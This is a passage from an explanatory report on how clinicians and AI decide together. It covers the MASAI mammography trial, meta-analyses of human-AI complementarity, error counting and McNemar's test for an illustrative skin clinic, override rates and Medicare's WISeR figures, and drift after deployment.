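*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Everett's trial. On 82 difficult endocrinology cases, it compared doctors who diagnosed first and then consulted the AI with doctors who had the AI throughout. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups, but with only five or six doctors in each, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The groups did differ in how much they agreed with the AI. When doctors who diagnosed first were wrong and the AI suggested something else, they corrected themselves between 35% and 47% of the time, depending on the doctor.

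Two other trials tested one protocol each. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 62.3% of the time without the AI and 74.6% of the time when it made suggestions during the consultation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, fixed written suggestions raised the equivalent figure from 37.2% to 57.5%, while the AI alone reached 77.1%. Because the nephrology trial tested only one protocol, it cannot show whether another would have closed the 20-point gap.

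*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a design that could answer such questions. The researchers would generate the AI's output once for each case and show the identical text to three groups. One group would only read it, another would also answer three verification questions, and the third could also challenge the AI and read its replies. A fourth group would work without the AI. The design has no results yet, and it could not show complementarity because it doesn't measure the AI alone. But a clinic could apply the central idea cheaply by saving the AI's verdicts on a few hundred old photographs and showing them to staff under two different protocols.

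### When the protocol makes little difference

Several experiments with lay people found that having them make their own prediction before seeing the AI's advice had little or no effect. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found only marginal gains, and another, by some of the same researchers, detected no difference. A third found that people who predicted first relied less on wrong advice.

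Explanations have had mixed results too. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite a review of ten studies of clinicians. Five found that explanations increased trust in the AI, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease trust, depending on the explanation. More trust would not necessarily help the skin clinic, because dermatologists who trusted the AI more would accept more of its verdicts both on the 80 photographs where it is right and they are wrong and on the 60 where it is wrong and they are right.

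Extra structure can even be harmful. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, participants who had to follow a structured procedure for working with AI produced worse documents than the control group and improved them more slowly. The groups worked at different times of day, which may explain part of this. The researchers think the procedure also mattered, because participants who carried it out fully scored 12.5 on average, while those who merely worked in parallel scored 9.8. However, more capable participants may have found the procedure easier to follow.

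The order seems to have a modest effect on average accuracy and a clearer effect on how readily people go along with the AI. This justifies recording it in a line or two, but not requiring everyone to use the same order. Decisions about who looks at which cases, as in the Scottish workflows, are a stronger reason to record the protocol.

### MASAI: a trial of one exact protocol

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the AI-supported protocol in unusual detail:

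1. Version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The readers can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas, but these stay hidden until the reader turns them on at the end of the reading.
4. The readers recall women in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.
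5. A reader can refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together.
6. If the program fails to process an examination, it gets the ordinary reading without AI.

The protocol thus combines three of the five types. The AI sorts the cases, gives its score before the radiologist's judgment, and adds its marks afterwards.

Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, with 772 and 765 false alarms respectively. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the AI. The extra detections could be harmless cancers that screening need not have found, so the main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women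 with the AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

*What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, states that the program contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial's confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit but doesn't establish a reduction. The company also credits Transpara with results that came from the combination of Transpara, the six rules above and sixteen mostly experienced radiologists.

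Even those rules don't fully describe what happened. Radiologists were supposed to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Either most of those findings were obvious false alarms, or the radiologists used more discretion than the instruction allowed. A hospital that enforced the instruction strictly might well have more false alarms than MASAI did.

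The benefit also seems to have grown during the trial. Detection was 20% higher with the AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial, so it must have been more than 29% higher among the later ones. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the program and coming to trust it. A hospital in its first month of using the program may therefore see a smaller benefit than the trial's average.

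### Using the same software differently

MASAI's results apply best to a hospital that uses the same version of Transpara, follows the same steps and already has two radiologists read each mammogram. Even then, the hospital's patients, mammography machines and usual recall rate may differ from those in Sweden.

For a screening programme that wants the AI to replace the second reader, a study from Stockholm is more relevant than the MASAI trial. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, an AI and one radiologist, reading independently, did as well as two radiologists and had fewer false positives. The study's senior author described MASAI as "a slightly different implementation of AI", but the difference is more than slight, because MASAI never counted the AI's verdict as a reader's. MASAI also gives no figure for how often a radiologist and the AI would have agreed on the wrong answer.

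A hospital that wants the AI to clear women with low scores without a radiologist can infer even less from MASAI. A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the published totals include any cancers radiologists found among women with low scores.

The reduction in work may not transfer either. MASAI's radiologists did 61,248 readings for 53,043 women, or about 1.15 per woman, compared with just over two in the control group. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a US clinic that adopted the MASAI protocol would do about 15% more reading, instead of the 44% less seen in MASAI. The clinic might still want to adopt the protocol if it found more cancers, but it would not get the reduction in work that is the software's best-known selling point.

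In all three cases, MASAI is a good reason to try the software and a poor source of numbers for the hospital's own record.

### Protocols in trial registries

A hospital might look for a trial that matches its own protocol by searching ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest international registry of clinical trials. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, ran an AI-related search there and found 5,828 records. People and a language model independently classified a random sample of 100. They disagreed on 30, and 23 of those disagreements were about whether anybody interacted with the AI, mostly whether a health professional did. A reader often couldn't tell whether a doctor was involved, let alone whether the doctor saw the output before or after making a judgment.

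In a follow-up by the same team, *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026), two people and six language models classified 15 records in more detail. Average agreement was 7.6 out of 8 on whether the AI was a tool, but 4.9 on whether the AI came after the person's own judgment and 4.1 on whether people oversaw the AI's actions. In one record, a device assessed patients' walking after joint replacement, and the patients then received six personalised exercises. Nurses removed unsuitable exercises, but the classifiers could not tell whether the nurses or the AI had chosen the exercises in the first place.

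The team picked some of the 15 because it expected them to be difficult. Nobody consulted the attached documents or published papers, which should be fuller under CONSORT-AI, so the results apply to registry entries and not to everything researchers disclose. They do show that free text is a poor way to record a protocol. The language models also answered "uncertain" less often than the people did, so a hospital that used one to search the registry could get a confident answer that the record does not support.

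### A protocol entry for the skin clinic

A short form with fixed questions would avoid most of this ambiguity. The skin clinic could complete one as follows.

| Question | Skin clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Which cases go through the AI? | All photographs of single lesions in adults |
| What does the AI receive? | The photograph only, without the dermatologist's opinion |
| Who sees what, and when? | A dermatologist examines the photograph, then opens the AI's verdict |
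| Does anyone record the first judgment? | Yes; the dermatologist enters "benign" or "malignant", and the software locks the entry before it displays the verdict |
| What happens when they disagree? | The dermatologist looks again and keeps or changes the first judgment |
| Who can override the AI? | One dermatologist can override "benign"; overriding "malignant" takes a second dermatologist's agreement, and otherwise the patient has a biopsy |
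| How much time do staff have? | Five minutes before seeing the verdict, half a minute to compare, and about seven more if they disagree |
| What happens when the AI is down? | Urgent photographs go to a dermatologist alone; others wait up to one working day |
| How often do staff depart from these rules? | In the last 1,000 cases, staff skipped the second dermatologist nine times |

Recording the first judgment is probably the most useful of these steps. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard research procedure, in which a person makes a prediction, receives advice and then makes a final decision. Researchers measure reliance on the advice by comparing the prediction with the final decision. Everett and colleagues got their 75% for unassisted doctors from the answers one group wrote before consulting the AI. If the skin clinic displayed the AI's verdict first, it would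 lose its running count of the clinicians' own errors and of the 140 disagreements. A low override rate would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the dermatologists agreed with the AI or that they had stopped thinking independently.

The extra time is small in the available studies. Everett's doctors took 57 seconds longer per case when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Some patients also care about the order itself. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read descriptions of medical consultations were more reassured when the doctor formed a view before using the AI.

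The override rule is deliberately lopsided because wrongly dismissing a warning of melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A clinic with different priorities could choose another rule, and readers would see that choice in its record.

The form should record how much time reviewers have, because authority to override the AI means little without time to use it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with relevant expertise to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear account of their role and some idea of where the AI was likely to fail. For the skin clinic, the times in the table add an average of about 1.5 minutes of work per photograph, which matches the interaction cost the clinic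 already reports. If managers later cut the appointment to three minutes, the entry would no longer be true, even though the AI and the written order of steps had not changed.

The row on departures is there because people don't always follow written rules, even in research. Six of the 70 doctors in Everett's study did not always follow the instructions, and all six were in the group that was supposed to answer first.

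Services also need a plan for when the AI fails. In MASAI, the program failed to process 342 women's examinations, so those women received the ordinary reading instead. This was easy because half the women in the trial were getting ordinary readings anyway. A service that had used the AI to cut its staff might have nobody available to do these readings. If the skin clinic's dermatologists worked without the AI on a day with 40 photographs, the clinic could expect between one and two extra errors. Letting the non-urgent photographs wait until the next day avoids most of these errors with little disadvantage, but a clinic that expected the AI to be down for a month would need a different rule.

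## Can a deployer measure how well people and AI decide together?

Anyone who reads the skin clinic's protocol form can see how staff use the AI, but not whether they use it well. To find that out, the clinic has to count errors:

team errors = AI errors − AI errors that staff correct + errors that staff add

Staff add an error when the AI is right and their final decision is wrong. If they correct 35 of the AI's 100 errors and add 20, they end up with 85. Another clinic with the same AI and photographs might correct 20 and add 35, ending up with 115.

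### Why the AI's accuracy is a poor guide

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, people working with it were 4 percentage points less accurate on hotel reviews and 17 points more accurate on birds.

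Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their meta-analysis of 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, gives some support for this. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 370 results are on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

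| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

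In a decision task, people choose between fixed options, such as "benign" and "malignant", while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so the apparent gain in those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

A clinic can't assume that the −0.27 applies to its own performance, because the results varied widely and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to tell whether this works better.

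### Results with generative AI

Most of the systems in that meta-analysis were older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a self-updating meta-analysis, covering only generative AI, in which AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

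Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The interval for this loss overlaps with that for the earlier one (*g* = −0.23), so the larger estimate is not enough to conclude that teams are getting worse.

On decision tasks, the AI alone now clearly outperforms people alone, while on creation tasks the two perform about equally well. The trial by Everett and colleagues and the nephrology trial fit this pattern, because in both the AI alone scored higher than doctors who used it. In the newer analysis, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin only where the AI alone outperformed people. A clinic whose dermatologists outperform its AI therefore shouldn't count on the +0.46 from the earlier experiments.

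In the newer analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results than people alone, and better results than whichever of the two performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some extracted numbers may be wrong.

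Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers apparently often skip this measurement, although it is usually the easiest of the three because it requires a computer and some old cases but no clinician's time. A deployer who has reference outcomes has little excuse for leaving it out.

### Four facts about each case

To calculate all three error counts, the clinic needs the dermatologist's first judgment, the AI's output, the final decision and the reference outcome for each photograph. If it has these for 1,000 photographs, it can sort the photographs as follows.

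| First judgment | AI output | Final decision | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 820 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

Adding the last three rows gives the clinicians' 120 errors, adding the second, third and sixth gives the AI's 100, and adding the third, fifth and sixth gives the team's 85. The three totals alone would not show that staff abandoned a correct judgment 25 times because the AI disagreed, which is the first thing a manager would want to discuss with them.

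Three of the four facts are easy to collect if the software locks the first judgment and logs the AI's output. The deployer should also store the date, the model version and whatever it needs to identify subgroups, because reconstructing these later is tedious and sometimes impossible.

Collecting reference outcomes may also improve the decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn, for instance because nobody told them whether their answers were right. Teams that received such feedback did somewhat better relative to whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different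 experiments, so the feedback may not have caused the gains. But a clinic that already has the laboratory results can show them to its dermatologists with almost no extra effort.

### How many photographs are enough?

The team made 15 fewer errors than the AI on the same 1,000 photographs. McNemar's test is a standard way to judge whether a difference like this could be luck. It ignores the photographs that the team and the AI both got right or both got wrong, and uses only the 35 errors that staff corrected and the 20 that they added:

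(35 − 20)² ÷ (35 + 20) = 225 ÷ 55 ≈ 4.1

The *p*-value is about 0.04, meaning that if staff were as likely to add an error as to correct one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. An exact version of the test, which avoids an approximation, gives about 0.06. These values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off, so the clinic has some evidence that its team beats the AI, but not strong evidence. The 95% interval for the gain runs from almost nothing to about 30 fewer errors per 1,000 photographs.

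With 200 photographs and the same rates, staff would correct seven errors and add four. The statistic would be 9 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.8, with a *p*-value of about 0.37. The interval would run from 17 more errors per 1,000 to 47 fewer, so the deployer could not tell whether staff increase or reduce errors.

The same net gain is less convincing when staff both correct and add more errors. If staff had corrected 25 errors and added 10, the statistic would be 225 ÷ 35 ≈ 6.4. If they had corrected 40 and added 25, it would be 225 ÷ 65 ≈ 3.5, and the *p*-value would be above 0.05. All three clinics would report 85 errors against the AI's 100, which is a good reason to publish the numbers of errors corrected and added as well as the totals.

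Showing that the AI helps the clinicians is easier. With the AI, they corrected 60 of their initial errors and made 25 new ones, so the statistic is 35² ÷ 85 ≈ 14.4 and the *p*-value is below 0.001. A deployer may therefore be confident that its staff decide better with the AI than without it, but still not know whether they outperform the AI alone.

If the true rates are those in the table, the clinic would need about 1,900 photographs for an 80% chance of detecting the team's advantage over the AI. That would take about ten weeks at 40 photographs a day, or about a year and a half at five a day, by which time the vendor may well have replaced the model. A small clinic could pool its counts with other clinics that use the same version and protocol, but the pooled figure would describe the group and could hide worse results at one clinic with untrained staff. If it can't find partners, it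 should publish its counts with their intervals and not claim complementarity.

None of these calculations accounts for differences between dermatologists. If one of four dermatologists made 25 of the 35 corrections, the clinic's result would depend heavily on her and might not hold when she went on leave.

### A loss hidden by the average

Suppose the clinic also recorded skin tone for the same 1,000 photographs.

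| Patients | Photographs | Clinicians' errors | AI's errors | Team's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 800 | 90 (11.3%) | 60 (7.5%) | 50 (6.3%) |
| Darker skin | 200 | 30 (15.0%) | 40 (20.0%) | 35 (17.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12.0%) | 100 (10.0%) | 85 (8.5%) |

The combination helps patients with lighter skin but harms those with darker skin, because seeing the AI's verdict leads the dermatologists to make five more errors on this group than they would make alone. Ferrario and colleagues warn that complementarity measured over a whole dataset can mask failures like this. The problem is plausible in dermatology, where Hekler and Buettner list gaps in performance by skin colour among the main barriers to clinical use of Google's skin-lesion system.

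If the clinic stopped using the AI for patients with darker skin, and nothing else changed, it would make 80 errors overall instead of 85. But 200 photographs of darker skin may be too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. If the AI's verdict led staff to correct five of their own errors and make ten new ones, McNemar's statistic would be 25 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.7 and the *p*-value about 0.2. At the present rate, the clinic would have to collect 5,000 photographs in total to get 1,000 of darker skin.

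Waiting that long before doing anything would be a mistake. The clinic could ask a second dermatologist to review the case whenever the AI and the first dermatologist disagree about a patient with darker skin, which takes time but denies nobody the technology. It could also run the AI on old photographs of darker skin with known outcomes to check quickly whether the AI's 20% error rate is real. The team's 17.5% error rate would remain uncertain, because old photographs can't show how staff would have reacted to the AI.

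If the clinic splits the data into twenty subgroups and tests each one, it should expect about one to cross the 0.05 significance threshold by chance. It can reduce this risk by choosing a few groups in advance, preferably ones where it already has some reason to expect trouble.

### Outcomes known only for some patients

The invented clinic has a reference outcome for every photograph, but a real clinic would not. Patients whose lesions look malignant have a biopsy, which provides a laboratory diagnosis, while those whose lesions are judged benign go home, and the clinic may never hear from them again. Statisticians call the resulting distortion in measured accuracy verification bias.

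Missing outcomes are particularly damaging when the clinic wants to know whether staff override the AI wisely. Suppose that 45 of the team's 55 overrides changed "malignant" to "benign", and ten changed "benign" to "malignant". Only the ten led to a biopsy. If five of those turned out to be melanomas, the clinic would conclude that its staff are right about half the time when they override the AI. Perhaps 30 of the other 45 overrides spared somebody a needless biopsy and 15 missed a melanoma, but the clinic would have no record of either outcome.

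The clinic could follow up a random sample of the patients it sent home. If it sent 800 people home, it might re-examine 200 of them some months later. If four had melanomas, the best estimate for all 800 would be 16. The 95% interval would be roughly 4 to 40, so the estimate is crude, but it is much better than assuming there were none. Linking the clinic's files to a cancer registry would cover more people at less cost, if the registry is complete and the clinic can wait.

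Reference outcomes are harder to obtain in other fields. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A benefits office can ask a second official to re-examine a sample of refused claims, but this only adds another opinion, which may reflect the same prejudices. A record should therefore state what the reference outcome was, how many cases had one and how the deployer chose those cases.

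### The unaided baseline

Once everyone uses the AI, the clinic can no longer measure how well its dermatologists would perform without it. Performance figures from before the clinic adopted the AI are a poor substitute, because the patients, cameras and staff have probably changed since.

The locked first judgment mostly solves this problem. But a dermatologist who knows she will see the AI's verdict may look less carefully. If so, the 120 errors overstate how badly she would do alone, and the AI appears to help more than it does. Her skills may also have changed after a year of working with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can't show how collaboration affects the skills people retain.

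The clinic could check by switching the AI off for an occasional session and telling staff in advance. Over 100 photographs, it might count 12 errors, with an interval from about 6% to 20%. That estimate is too imprecise to replace the first judgments as the baseline, but it would reveal a serious problem with them. At the clinic's present rates, the check would expose patients to three or four extra errors. Some clinics would reasonably refuse to run it, and they should then state that their baseline comes from people who expected help.

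### Reader studies

A clinic that lacks outcome data and a baseline might turn to a reader study, in which clinicians assess old cases with known outcomes, with and without the AI. Reader studies are quick and put no patients at risk, but they differ from clinical work. The readers know that their assessments won't affect a patient's care, and researchers usually include far more diseased cases than a clinic would see.

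The mix of cases can change whether an AI alone or a team using it scores higher, even if everyone behaves the same. Suppose the AI catches 96% of melanomas and correctly clears 88% of benign lesions, while the team catches 90% and clears 92%.

| | Errors per 1,000 when half are malignant | Errors per 1,000 when 5% are malignant |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 116 |
| Team | 90 | 81 |

The AI outperforms the team in the reader study, but the team makes far fewer errors in the clinic because most lesions there are benign and the team is better at recognizing those. The clinic can correct for the different mix of lesions if the study reports missed cancers and false alarms separately. It cannot correct this way for the effects of fatigue, interruptions or a full waiting room.

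Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for teams, but researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. According to an analysis cited by Hekler and Buettner, only 22 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices had been validated in randomised trials. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the arrangements in their 106 experiments may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. A reader study can help a clinic decide whether to try a system, but after a few months of use, the clinic's own counts are usually more useful, even if they are incomplete.

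### Override rates as a substitute

Override rates are tempting because a manager can calculate them the same day from the AI outputs and final decisions that the software already stores, without a reference outcome or the person's first judgment.

With two possible verdicts, every override either corrects an AI error or introduces a new one. The improvement over the AI is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, so a deployer can learn very little about it from the number of overrides, which counts both together.

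| AI errors corrected | Errors added | Override rate | Team errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 3.5% | 85 |
| 35 | 20 | 5.5% | 85 |
| 40 | 25 | 6.5% | 85 |
| 20 | 35 | 5.5% | 115 |

Three clinics in this table have the same number of errors but different override rates. Two clinics have the same override rate, but one makes 30 more errors than the other. If the skin clinic knew only that the AI made 100 errors and that staff overrode it 55 times, it could conclude only that its team made between 45 and 155 errors.

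A clinic can still use the override rate to decide what to investigate. If staff never override an AI that is wrong on one photograph in ten, they are probably not checking it. If one dermatologist overrides it ten times as often as her colleagues, the clinic should find out why. In both cases, the clinic still needs outcomes to know whether the decisions were right.

### The WISeR approval figures

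People can easily read too much into these numbers. For example, Nonalgorithmic treats the rise in the Texas approval rate in Medicare's WISeR pilot, from 62% to 84%, as a measure of how often reviewers reversed the AI.

The 62% may not measure the AI's decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes the figures to Washington Post Intelligence. It describes them as approvals "on the first submission" and approvals after physician review at Cohere Health, which runs the programme in Texas. The figures appeared in the press in June 2026, months before the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published its first batch of records, so they did not first appear in the EFF's releases.

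The difference matters because of how the Texas procedure works. West's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports Cohere's statement that it approves most online requests in real time. A clinician must review a request before the company denies it. After a denial, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request and ask to discuss it with a specialist. Some later approvals could therefore have come after the doctor supplied a missing document or spoke with someone by phone, and in those cases the AI's original rejection may have been correct. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn the documentation requirements, which suggests that paperwork accounts for at least part of the gap.

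A reversal can be hard to classify, as the case of one patient in Washington State shows. According to a report from Senator Cantwell's office, WISeR denied his request for a spinal injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, after his provider had appealed. Under the programme's rules, a clinician should already have reviewed the denial. If so, the approval reversed a human decision, and it would be wrong to count it as an override of the AI.

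The rules also require clinician review only for denials, so a wrong approval can go through unchecked, with no override in the log. A vendor could raise its apparent agreement with reviewers by having its AI approve more.

Records that EFF released in September 2026 show that Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, had not finished its software before the launch and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. That would produce a 100% approval rate and no overrides, without any assessment of the requests. Virtix, the vendor for Washington State, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Neither approval rate measures how many patients needed the treatment. Comparing them with private Medicare Advantage plans, which fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, doesn't help much either, because those plans cover different patients and a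 different range of services.

The physicians who review Texas requests work at the vendor, which profits from denials. The vendor loses its payment for a denial that is reversed on appeal, but a low quality score reduces its payments by only 5% to 10%. According to the Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the AI, while the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, replies that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. A low override rate would be consistent with both positions.

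The later release did not fill the gap. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages. These include letters, described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork and, in Virtix's case, questionable patterns of denials. The letters are good evidence of administrative trouble but, as Hanson points out, they do not show how individual patients fared.

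CMS could learn much more from a modest audit in which independent clinicians reviewed 300 approvals and 300 denials chosen at random. The clinicians would be paid the same whatever they decided and would not know the AI's output. If they disagreed with 20% of the sampled denials, the rate across all denials would probably be between 15% and 25%. The audit would provide expert opinion rather than a record of which patients got better, but it would cover wrong approvals as well as wrong denials. To separate the AI's errors from those of the original reviewers, CMS would also need the AI's output on each request as first submitted, before any doctor added a document or any reviewer changed the answer.

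## What should be watched after launch?

Drift can make the skin clinic's figure of 85 errors in 1,000 out of date when the cases, the data that reach the AI, or the users change. The clinic needs to know which of these has changed, because more training for dermatologists will not fix a problem with the camera.

### Different patients

The sepsis model that scored only 0.63 in Michigan in 2021 came from Epic, a large health records vendor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside evaluations of the model and reports a combined score of 0.65. Epic released a new version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version scored higher than the old one at all four,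 but its score ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

Wong and colleagues think differences between the patients explain much of this gap. Sepsis that begins before or soon after arrival is easier to predict than sepsis in someone who has been in hospital for a week with other illnesses. In Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth.

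These differences are between hospitals, not over time, but a hospital that opened a transplant unit could expect its own results to become more like Michigan's. Even a change in how common sepsis is would matter. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, about a quarter of the visits the model flagged involved sepsis. If sepsis became half as common there and the model stayed just as good at recognising it, that share would drop to about 15%, and nurses would have more reason to ignore the alerts.

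The mix of patients changed at four Polish endoscopy centres after the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports 795 examinations in about three months before the centres introduced an AI that detects polyps, and 1,382 in a similar period afterwards. Among patients examined without the AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. A centre that monitored only its detection rate could therefore mistake a fall caused by younger patients for a decline in its doctors' performance.

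### A software upgrade on the scanner

The data feed is everything between the patient and the AI, including cameras, scanners and laboratory systems. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's recalls in Scotland roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

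*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Google's mammography AI. The AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older model by the same manufacturer. The team then ran the AI silently at two London screening services, so its output did not affect anyone's care, using thresholds they had set on images from years earlier.

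Cancer outcomes take years to arrive, so Kelly and colleagues watched the AI's recall rate instead. They wanted it to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's rate, and they reviewed it after about two weeks.

| | AI's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
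| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

The new threshold brought service 1 just within the limit, but service 2 stayed well outside it. Part of the improvement at service 1 came from the human readers, who had started to recall more women. Any limit that compares the AI with people has this weakness, because the people can drift too.

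The AI was still about as good at telling cancers from healthy breasts as it had been on the older images. The threshold was wrong, and that is much easier to fix than the model. Without this check, staff at a live service might have noticed the problem only when arbitration meetings had more cases than they could handle.

Data feeds can also fail through delay. Epic's new sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. If a hospital's laboratory slowed down, more patients would meet the criteria before they had a usable score, even though the model had not changed.

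### Doctors who have got used to the AI

The Polish centres are also the best-known example of a change in users. After the launch, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations without the AI before the launch with those on the "off" days afterwards. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the launch and 22.4% on the "off" days, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which is also below the pre-launch rate, although that difference could be due to chance.

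The younger patients cannot account for all of the six-point fall. Given the detection rates in the two age groups, the share of patients over 60 would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points to produce it, but the median age dropped by only three years. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the workload nearly doubled, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking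 at the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find.

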